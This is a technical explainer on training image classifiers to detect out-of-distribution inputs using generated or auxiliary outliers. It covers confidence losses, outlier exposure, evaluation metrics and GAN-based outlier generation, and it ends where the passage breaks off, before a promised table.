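# Training classifiers to flag unfamiliar inputs with outliers generated by variational autoencoders and GANs

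## What the classifier must learn and the tools used to teach it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning model has no sound basis for judging. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled pictures of, say, ten kinds of object and assigns every new picture to one of the ten. It also gives one of these ten labels to a picture of an eleventh kind, often with high probability. One family of methods addresses this by also training the classifier on artificial examples of unfamiliar input. These examples come from a generative model, a second network that learns to produce new data resembling a given collection. The two kinds of generative model used longest for this purpose are the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the variational autoencoder (VAE).

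Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that several research communities worked separately on closely related versions of this task under different names. Open-set recognition usually holds back some classes of a single dataset and tests whether the model detects them. OOD detection usually treats one whole dataset as known and other datasets as unknown. Methods transfer fairly freely between the two settings, but test scores can't be compared across them.

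### Why a classifier has an answer for everything

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes computes one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, for an input $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The class probabilities are positive and sum to one for every input, so the classifier assigns every input to some class and has no output for "none of these". Adding the same amount to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so an input with weak evidence for every class can produce exactly the same probabilities as one with strong evidence for every class. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log P(y\mid x)$ for the correct label $y$, averaged over the training examples. This loss doesn't directly constrain the probabilities for inputs away from those examples.

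A toy problem from Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, makes the consequence easy to calculate. Two classes of points form round Gaussian clouds of unit variance in the plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). If the classes are equally common, Bayes's rule gives the log-odds of the right-hand class as 20 times the horizontal coordinate, and the vertical coordinate has no effect. A point at (10, 40), forty standard deviations from the nearest centre, therefore gets the same near-certain label as the centre. Even a perfect solution to the classification problem can thus be confident far from the data, so poor training is not the only cause.

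Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident along almost every direction leading away from the origin. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so far enough out along a straight line, the gap between the largest and second-largest logits grows in proportion to distance. The softmax exponentiates that gap, so a gap of 5 makes the top class about 148 times as probable as the second, and a gap of 10 about 22,000 times. The gap stops growing only if the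 leading classes' logits have the same slope along the line, and ordinary training does nothing to make those slopes equal.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because it needs an unbounded input space and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Vernekar and colleagues reply that high confidence only requires one logit to be much larger than the others, which can happen within that range. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) provides direct evidence that it does. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) was given random Gaussian noise, its top probability averaged 91%.

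### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the classifier's labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other. *OpenOOD v1.5*, a broad benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), formally defines a distribution as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Its image tests use a more workable rule based on labels, under which an image is OOD if its true class is missing from the classifier's list. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore in-distribution for a classifier that has a dog class, even though its pixels differ greatly from those of the sharp training photographs, and a detector that flags it has made a mistake.

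Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of object photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as near-OOD. Their far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers (the SVHN dataset), surface textures and scenery. Near-OOD images can be very similar to the training images, since CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks. The benchmark also excludes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images because their subjects overlapped with CIFAR's classes.

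There is no agreed boundary between near and far. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), called a dataset near if only its categories differed and far if its visual style differed as well. Zhang and colleagues found that distinction too ambiguous for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The greater difficulty of detecting near-OOD images there therefore follows from how the datasets were sorted. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detection, measures similarity with CLIP, a network that represents images as vectors, and adds a third grade called "farther".

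### From a score to a detector

A detector needs a threshold $\lambda$ and a score $S(x)$ that is higher for stranger inputs. It flags $x$ as OOD when $S(x)\ge\lambda$. The simplest score comes from the classifier itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. A lower MSP means a less familiar input, so the outlier score is either the negative of the MSP or one minus the MSP.

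MSP was useful in the noise experiment even though the probabilities for noise were far too high, because real digits mostly received even higher ones. A randomly chosen digit outranked a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time and outranked a randomly chosen image of a typeface letter 85% of the time. These results come from small networks in 2016, but they are still useful for showing that probabilities can rank inputs well without being accurate.

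The percentages above are AUROC values. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The other common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector finds 95% of the positives.

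Suppose a detector scores forty images, twenty of each kind, by one minus the MSP:

| Outlier score | In-distribution images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 17 |

There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image. The seventeen OOD images at 0.70 outscore all twenty in-distribution images, which accounts for 340 pairs. The two at 0.10 outscore ten each, which adds 20, and the one at 0.01 outscores none. AUROC is 360/400, or 90%.

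The same detector and scores can give different FPR95 values, depending on which group counts as positive. If OOD images are the positives, the detector must flag nineteen of the twenty, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.10. It then also flags ten of the twenty in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 50%. If in-distribution images are the positives, the detector must accept nineteen of them, which puts the threshold just above 0.20. It then also accepts three of the twenty OOD images, so FPR95 is 15%.

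Papers on generated outliers differ in which inputs they count as positive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts OOD inputs as positive. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) and *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) count in-distribution inputs as positive. Lee and colleagues report the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate (85% in the example), and subtracting it from 100 gives an FPR95 comparable with Vernekar's. Neither figure can be converted to Hendrycks's, because the two conventions use different points on the curve.

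Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed, so the choice of positive class doesn't affect it. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which papers also often report, does change under the same swap.

Papers still disagree about which group to call positive, even though the discrepancy is known. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in use and some papers that never state theirs. OpenOOD treated in-distribution as positive in its first version and switched to OOD as positive in version 1.5. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the older convention. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) also keeps in-distribution as positive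 and renames Hendrycks's measure a false negative rate. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) has a better practice, which is to add a subscript to FPR95 showing which group is positive.

Neither measure can be used to choose a threshold. A deployed detector uses one threshold for all inputs, whereas a benchmark may in effect choose a new one for each OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set the threshold of ODIN, a refinement of MSP, so that it wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. It then missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images, 11.4% of scenes from a dataset called LSUN, and 50.9% of house numbers. The benchmark labels house numbers far-OOD and Tiny ImageNet near-OOD, so its labels don't reliably predict which datasets will be hard for a particular detector.

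### The confidence loss

MSP can only separate the two groups if the classifier's probabilities do. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the training and left the detector alone. Their confidence loss adds a penalty on outliers to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

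Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_{\text{in}}$ for the training distribution, $P_{\text{out}}$ for the source of outliers and $\mathcal{U}$ for the uniform distribution, which gives each class probability $1/K$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts; Lee and colleagues tried values from 0, which is ordinary training, to 2. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction departs from uniform:

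$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P\big)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{P(k\mid x)}$$

Suppose a network with ten classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The first class contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.91), about −0.22, and the other nine together contribute 0.9 × ln(0.1/0.01), about 2.07. The total is about 1.85 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If every class had a probability of 0.1, the total would be exactly 0.

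The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. With the uniform distribution first, the penalty grows without limit as the small predicted probabilities approach zero, so extreme confidence on an outlier incurs a large penalty. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.991 for one class and 0.001 for each of the others gives a penalty of about 3.9 nats, whereas the reverse divergence can never exceed ln 10, about 2.3. The slope of the penalty with respect to each logit is $P(k\mid x)-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, the slope is +0.81 for the confident class and −0.09 for each of the rest, so a training step lowers one logit sharply and raises the other nine slightly.

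What would the loss produce if the network were flexible enough to minimise it perfectly? Minimising it separately at each point $x$ gives

$$P^*(k\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(k\mid x)+\beta\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\beta\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where the lower-case $p$'s are densities and true label probabilities. Where there are data and no outliers, the answer is the ordinary class probability. Where there are outliers and no data, it is uniform. Where there is neither, the fraction is 0/0 and the loss has no preference at all. Whatever the network does in those empty regions comes from how it happens to extrapolate, and for images they make up most of the input space. Most of the disputes about generated outliers go back to that gap.

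Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the same kind of penalty on real images. In place of $P_{\text{out}}$ it puts an auxiliary outlier dataset, a large collection of real examples with the test-time OOD data kept out. For classifiers scored by MSP the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};f(x))\big]$$

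Here $f_y(x)$ is a probability rather than a logit, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty, unrelated to the detector's threshold. $H$ is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction. It equals the KL divergence plus the constant $\log K$, so the penalty in the example above is about 4.15 instead of 1.85, but the training steps are identical. "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and in most experiments applies the loss to an already trained classifier for a few more passes over the data. Mathematically, outlier exposure differs from the confidence loss on generated images only in where the outliers come from.

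### Two generative models

A GAN consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator $G$ takes a random vector $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the scheme in 2014, and Lee and colleagues write its objective as

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

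Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. One step takes a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones and adjusts the discriminator to raise the expression, by giving higher outputs for real images and lower ones for generated images. The next step adjusts the generator to lower the second term. A generated image that the discriminator rates at 0.1 contributes −0.11 to that term, and one rated at 0.9 contributes −2.30, so the generator's weights move towards producing images that the discriminator rates as real. For a fixed generator with density $p_G$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{in}}(x)/(p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_G(x))$, which is one half everywhere if the generator matches the data exactly. In practice, GANs often fall well short of this match. Salehi and colleagues list as problems unstable training and mode collapse, in which the generator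 produces only a few kinds of output.

A VAE also has two networks, but both are trained toward the same objective. The encoder maps an image to a distribution over short codes, described by a mean and a spread. The decoder maps a code back to an image. The space of codes is called the latent space. For MNIST, Vernekar and colleagues compressed each image from 784 pixels to 8 numbers. The VAE is trained both to reproduce the original image and to keep the codes close to a simple standard distribution, usually a Gaussian. Because of the second requirement, a random draw from that distribution decodes to a plausible new image.

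The compression relies on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that real images lie near a low-dimensional surface within the huge space of possible pixel patterns. The decoder maps codes to images near that surface. In a conditional VAE, both networks also receive the class label, so the decoder can turn a code into a 7 or a shirt, and each class has its own cloud of codes. GANs can use labels in a similar way. A VAE is more convenient than a basic GAN for making outliers because its encoder shows where the training images lie in latent space, and therefore where they are sparse.

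Both models learn to imitate the training data, but a perfect imitation is useless as an outlier. If $p_{\text{out}}=p_{\text{in}}$, then with ten classes, $\beta=1$ and unambiguous labels, the ideal classifier assigns 0.55 to the correct class and 0.05 to each of the others on every genuine training image. The penalty therefore lowers confidence on images the classifier should be sure about, and has no benefit away from the data, where there are still no training examples.

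Lee and colleagues showed that an ordinary GAN imitates its training data. When they trained one on points from two Gaussian clouds, its samples filled the dense middle of the clouds, and when they trained one on MNIST, its samples looked like digits. Training a classifier on ordinary GAN samples still improved detection often, though not always, in their experiments. They suggest the improvement occurs because an imperfect GAN accidentally generates a few samples where the training data is sparse.

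Producing such samples deliberately requires changing either how the generator is trained or how it is sampled. Lee and colleagues added a term to the generator's objective that favours images on which the classifier is unsure. Vernekar and colleagues left the VAE's training unchanged. They decoded latent codes from the sparse edge of each class's distribution, and also moved real images slightly off the surface formed by the decoder's outputs.

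## Choosing where the outliers come from

Training with the confidence loss requires outliers, but nobody has a sample of everything a classifier might encounter in use. Developers have three substitutes. Random noise is easy to generate in unlimited amounts. An auxiliary outlier dataset provides real examples that have already been collected. When no such dataset exists, a generative model fitted to the classifier's own training data can produce outliers. Even with the same loss and network, the source of the outliers can determine whether detection improves at all.

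### How much space there is to cover

If inputs had only two coordinates, a developer could cover the whole plane with a grid of outliers. With ten values per axis, the grid would have 100 points. Each further coordinate multiplies the count by ten, so the grid for a 28-by-28 greyscale image, with one coordinate per pixel, has $10^{784}$ points. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates, so its grid has $10^{3072}$ points. Even a collection of 80 million images could cover only a negligible fraction of either grid.

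Lee and colleagues used a two-dimensional problem to show that the placement of outliers matters as well as their number. They trained a small network on two classes of points, each drawn from a Gaussian, and computed the confidence loss on 100 outliers. When the outliers came from a square spanning −50 to 50 on both axes, the network remained overconfident in regions near the labelled points. When the outliers came from a square spanning −20 to 20, the network was confident only around the labelled points. Its predictions were close to uniform across the rest of the larger square, even in the outer part, where it had seen no outliers.

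The large square has an area of 10,000 and the small one 1,600, so about 16 of every 100 points scattered over the large square land inside the small one. With 784 coordinates instead of two, that share falls from $0.4^2$ to $0.4^{784}$, or about $10^{-312}$. A uniform sample of any feasible size would then have no points near the data.

Lee and colleagues expected the large square to work too if it held enough points. They suggest that low confidence at the edge of the data may spread to everything beyond it, which would make nearby outliers the most efficient. Their experiment supports this for one network on one small problem. The spread depends on how the network extrapolates beyond the outliers, which the experiment tested only up to 50.

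A calculation in *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer reason to avoid distant outliers. It assumes that the known data form a Gaussian cloud of unit variance around the origin, and that the training and test outliers form similar clouds elsewhere. The best boundary between the known data and the training outliers is then halfway between their centres. Suppose the test outliers are centred 4 units from the origin. If the training outliers are centred there too, the boundary is at 2, and the detector misses 2.3% of the test outliers. If the training outliers are centred 10 units away in the same direction, the boundary is at 5, and the detector misses 84%.

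Mirzaei and colleagues focus mainly on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool the detector. An attacker who can move each point by half a unit raises the two miss rates to 6.7% and 93%.

Their second result is about the direction of the outliers from the data. Suppose the test outliers can lie anywhere at a fixed distance from the data, while the training outliers form one tight cluster. In the worst case, the test outliers are all on the opposite side and the detector misses every one. Spreading the training outliers over the whole sphere at that distance solves this, because the boundary becomes a smaller sphere around the data. But covering the sphere brings back the counting problem. Placing just one outlier for each combination of plus and minus signs on 784 axes would take $2^{784}$ outliers, about $10^{236}$.

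Image classifiers evidently don't need such complete coverage. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained networks to separate one ImageNet class from all the others, using random natural images as outliers. A standard classifier needed only 256 outliers to beat the best earlier methods, and one well-chosen outlier was enough for an AUROC of 79.3%. The grid gives all pixel patterns equal weight, but photographs occupy a tiny part of that space and share features that a network can reuse.

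The figure of 256 outliers doesn't directly apply to a classifier with many known classes. Liznerski and colleagues needed more outliers when they merged many classes into one known group. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, standard classifiers needed a lot of outlier data to perform well.

### Why noise usually fails

In theory, uniform noise is a sound choice. Liznerski and colleagues cite proofs that a classifier trained to separate data from uniform noise will, with unlimited samples, find the regions where the data density exceeds a chosen level. The formula for the best GAN discriminator shows why. If the generator's density is a constant $u$, the output is $p_{\text{in}}(x)/(p_{\text{in}}(x)+u)$, which depends only on the data density. The difficulty is that the noise has to fill the space, which takes many samples.

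Noise remains common outside image classification. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) surveyed methods for data in tables of attributes in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, and found that the most frequent was uniform sampling from a box around the data. They also tested points spread evenly by a Latin hypercube design, which divides every attribute's range into equal intervals and uses each interval once. These points worked about as well for detecting outliers as points from methods designed for that purpose. However, they warn that when data has many attributes, uninformative outliers soon take a lot of computation to process. An outlier far from the data is easy to classify, and it may even pull the classifier's boundary away from the data.

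Noise images are also too easy to recognise. If each of 784 pixels takes a random value between 0 and 1, the image's average brightness has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so nearly all such images average between 0.48 and 0.52. Their neighbouring pixels are also unrelated. A network can satisfy the penalty by detecting these regularities without learning anything about unfamiliar objects.

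Hendrycks and colleagues saw this with a milder form of noise. When they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern, and its detection of other OOD inputs did not improve. Lee and colleagues similarly found that photographs from Tiny ImageNet or LSUN were more useful outliers than synthetic noise for a classifier of house numbers.

More recent results are consistent with this. When Mirzaei and colleagues used Gaussian noise as the outliers for six image collections, the average AUROC was 54.8%, barely above chance. With ImageNet photographs instead of noise and the same training, it was 76.6%. They also trained these detectors on adversarially altered images, which tends to lower scores on unaltered ones, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

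### What makes a real dataset useful

Real photographs can also fail as outliers. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as outliers, and an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. The table gives the percentage of OOD images each detector flagged while accepting 95% of in-distribution images.

| Known data | Outliers in training | OOD test images | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
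|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Gaussian noise | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 56.1 | 100.0 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to detect house numbers almost perfectly but became slightly worse at detecting other photographs. The SVHN classifier improved on every test set. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to poor coverage. House numbers look much alike, so a CIFAR-10 classifier can satisfy the penalty by learning to recognise digits, which doesn't help it detect a picture of a bedroom. CIFAR-10 photographs share no such narrow feature. The easiest rule for the SVHN classifier is probably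 to assign low confidence to anything that isn't a digit, which works for all four test sets.

The CIFAR-10 classifier in this experiment was already a poor detector after ordinary training, with an AUROC of 39.6% on Tiny ImageNet, worse than chance. Training with the SVHN outliers lowered it to 31.8%. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues averaged 89.3% on their own test sets. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar outliers is therefore more trustworthy than the exact size of the drops in AUROC.

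Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes they used as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more barely helped. (Their tests had one out-of-distribution image for every five in-distribution images, so random scores would give about 17%.) They conclude that the diversity of the outliers matters as well as their number. But CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so unless they held the total fixed, more classes also meant more images.

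Two of their other results better separate the effect of variety from that of size. Using all of CIFAR-10 as outliers, with 50,000 training images but only ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Yet 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied web collection, worked almost as well as the roughly 800,000 they often used, so adding more images seems to help little once a set is varied enough.

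The outliers don't have to look like the inputs the detector will later face. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier with natural photographs as outliers, it became better at detecting emojis. For a classifier of sentiment in film reviews, switching the outliers from Wikipedia text to Project Gutenberg books changed the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%, although the two are written in very different styles.

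Resemblance to the training data matters more, partly because the network can otherwise use a superficial difference to identify outliers. In a language-modelling experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues converted the outlier text to lower case and removed characters that never occurred in the known text. Otherwise, a single capital letter could have identified an outlier. They report that bringing outlier text closer to the known text improved detection significantly.

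Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared outlier sets at different distances from the known data. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 and tested both on Tiny ImageNet, which none of the outlier sets included. The nearest set consisted of GAN images designed to look like CIFAR-100 images without belonging to any of its classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

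| Outliers in training | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52 | 81.84 |
| SVHN | 80.02 | 82.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.11 | 82.98 |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.40 | 85.63 |

The order is the same for both networks, but the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is only 0.2 points for the Wide ResNet. Similar images made from ImageNet contained oddly arranged patches of the original classes but no recognisable object. An outlier can therefore be useful without depicting anything real, which qualifies Hendrycks and colleagues' preference for realistic data.

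Mirzaei and colleagues ran a related test on ALOE and ATD, two detectors that train on adversarially altered images and use Tiny ImageNet as their outlier set. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar test data, they replaced Tiny ImageNet with SVHN, MNIST or Gaussian noise and changed nothing else. Detection got notably worse, especially under adversarial attack, and they attribute this to the new outlier sets being farther from CIFAR-10.

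Neither comparison separates the effect of the outliers' distance from the effect of their variety. SVHN and MNIST each contain ten classes of digit, so they are less varied than Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of object. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment, the generator was trained on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, so the nearest outliers may also have been the most varied.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried hard-example mining, which gives extra weight to the outliers that the classifier handles worst. This improved detection of the most difficult anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise and other inputs without natural local structure, so hard examples alone were not enough.

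Outliers can also retain too much of the known data. Mirzaei and colleagues blended ImageNet images with images of the known class, then scored each outlier set on a measure that increases with diversity and closeness to the known class. For CIFAR-10, the blends scored 3.34 and unblended ImageNet images scored 3.21, but training on the blends gave an AUROC of 59.4%, compared with 87.3% for the unblended images. Gaussian noise scored 0.02 and still gave 64.4%. One likely reason is that a blend still shows part of a known object, so the detector learns to reject features it should accept. Even diverse outliers close to the known data can train a detector poorly if their content isn't clearly different from the known classes.

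### When no suitable dataset exists

Web photographs make poor outliers for many specialised images. Liznerski and colleagues found that random natural images were not very informative for surface textures or for MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured items. In MVTec-AD, the known images may be intact screws and the unknown ones defective screws, and a network can separate screws from landscapes without learning to detect scratches.

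The comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues also includes medical images. Each test treated one class as known, and the table gives AUROC in per cent on unaltered images.

| Known images | Gaussian noise | ImageNet | RODEO's generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Head CT scans | 59.0 | 61.8 | 87.3 |
| Covid-19 chest X-rays | 40.7 | 62.7 | 79.6 |
| Manufactured items (MVTec-AD) | 41.9 | 64.6 | 61.5 |

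Generating outliers instead of using ImageNet brought almost no benefit for CIFAR-10 but added more than 25 points for head scans. It did not help with manufactured items, so generated outliers aren't always better for specialised subjects. The comparison comes from the team that developed the generation method. Because that method relies on image and text models already trained on large outside collections, the results show that targeted outliers can help, but not that a generator can work without outside data.

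A dataset may also be unsuitable because it contains the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images before using it, and removed the thousand standard ImageNet classes from a larger version of ImageNet. Without such filtering, the confidence loss lowers the classifier's confidence on known classes that appear among the outliers. Suppose dogs are one of ten equally common classes, 5% of the outlier images show similar dogs, and $\beta=1$. The loss is then minimized when the classifier gives a dog photograph a "dog" probability of (0.1 + 0.005)/(0.1 + 0.05), or 70%, when it should be close to 100%. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because other pictures of dogs have the same effect.

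Licences, privacy rules and consent requirements can rule out a technically suitable dataset, and a dataset can also become unavailable. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images for their CIFAR and SVHN experiments, but its creators no longer offer it. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* reports that they built it in 2006 by copying more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, and automatically downloading matching images from search engines. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that it contained racist and sexist labels and photographs taken without the subjects' consent.

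The creators withdrew the collection in 2020. They apologised and explained that its size and its small images made the offensive content hard for people to recognise (statement reprinted in The Next Web, 2020). They said it "will not be put back online" (Silicon Republic) and asked researchers to delete existing copies (VentureBeat). Researchers who comply can't exactly repeat the original outlier-exposure experiments on CIFAR and SVHN.

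Later experiments have used other collections, including Tiny ImageNet in the tests of ALOE and ATD, and ImageNet in RODEO's comparison. Tiny ImageNet is far smaller, with 100,000 training images, but the result with 50,000 web images suggests that size alone is not a major obstacle. A bigger problem is that OpenOOD v1.5 uses Tiny ImageNet as a near-OOD test for CIFAR-10 classifiers, so a developer who trains on it can no longer treat it as an unfamiliar test set.

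### Criteria for choosing

The choice of outliers should start with whatever is known about likely failures. Steinbuss and Böhm give the example of a maintainer who knows how faults in a system are distributed and can sample from that distribution. Such knowledge is usually incomplete, but even a list of plausible confusions, such as other birds that a garden-bird classifier might encounter, narrows the search.

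The developer should next look for a real dataset that covers those cases, is legally usable and has no images of the known classes. Its resolution, colour, compression and framing should match the training data, so that the classifier can't identify outliers from any one of these properties alone. If several datasets qualify, a more varied one is preferable to a larger one. Based on the CIFAR results, dozens of classes and tens of thousands of images are a reasonable starting point for small photographs. The set should include some outliers close to the known classes and some further away. Noise is best kept to a small part of the set, where it helps the classifier detect inputs such as sensor failures.

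Generated outliers are most attractive when the available datasets are too distant from the known data or overlap with it. The generator's training data must represent the known classes well, because the generator can otherwise place outliers in gaps in the sample where legitimate inputs belong. The generator must also be capable of modelling that kind of data. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues excluded all text, a large collection of scenes and Tiny ImageNet from their GAN comparison because the GANs of the time couldn't generate them reliably.

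## Generating outliers with a GAN

An ordinary GAN learns to imitate its training data, so its generator needs an additional goal to produce outliers. Lee and colleagues trained the generator to produce images that look fairly real but that the classifier labels with low confidence. At the same time, they trained the classifier on those images as outliers.

### The joint objective

The method trains a generator $G$, a discriminator $D$ and a classifier with weights $\theta$ on a single expression:

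$$\min_G\max_D\min_\theta\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{(a)}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]}_{\text{(b)}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]}_{\text{(c)}}$$

Here $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images. Term (a) is the usual cross-entropy and involves only the classifier. Term (c) is the ordinary GAN objective, which keeps the samples near the data by training the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Term (b) is the penalty from the confidence loss, with generated images as the outliers. It trains the generator to produce images on which the classifier is uncertain, and it trains the classifier to be more uncertain on generated images.

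For the generator, term (b) substitutes for a measure of data density. Lee and colleagues assume that $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ is roughly $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)))$, so images with a low penalty lie where data are sparse. An earlier GAN for semi-supervised learning used a separate density model, which Lee and colleagues considered computationally demanding to train. But a classifier's confidence is a good substitute only if it is lower away from the data, and ordinary classifiers often stay confident there.

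Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of random vectors and a batch of training images. Update the discriminator to give higher outputs for the real images and lower outputs for the generated ones.
2. Draw new random vectors. With the classifier fixed, update the generator to lower the average of $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ plus $\beta$ times the KL penalty.
3. Draw new random vectors and a batch of labelled training images. With the generator fixed, update the classifier to lower its cross-entropy on the real images plus $\beta$ times the penalty on the generated ones.
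4. Return to step 1 until training settles. Then discard the generator and discriminator, and score new inputs with the classifier's MSP.

GAN training in general is not guaranteed to converge. Lee and colleagues argue that this procedure must converge because every update lowers the objective, but step 1 is designed to raise it.

The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between realism and uncertainty in the generator's loss. Suppose the generator could produce any of three images for a ten-class digit classifier. The table uses invented numbers to show each image's discriminator output, KL penalty in nats, and generator loss at three values of $\beta$. A lower loss is better.

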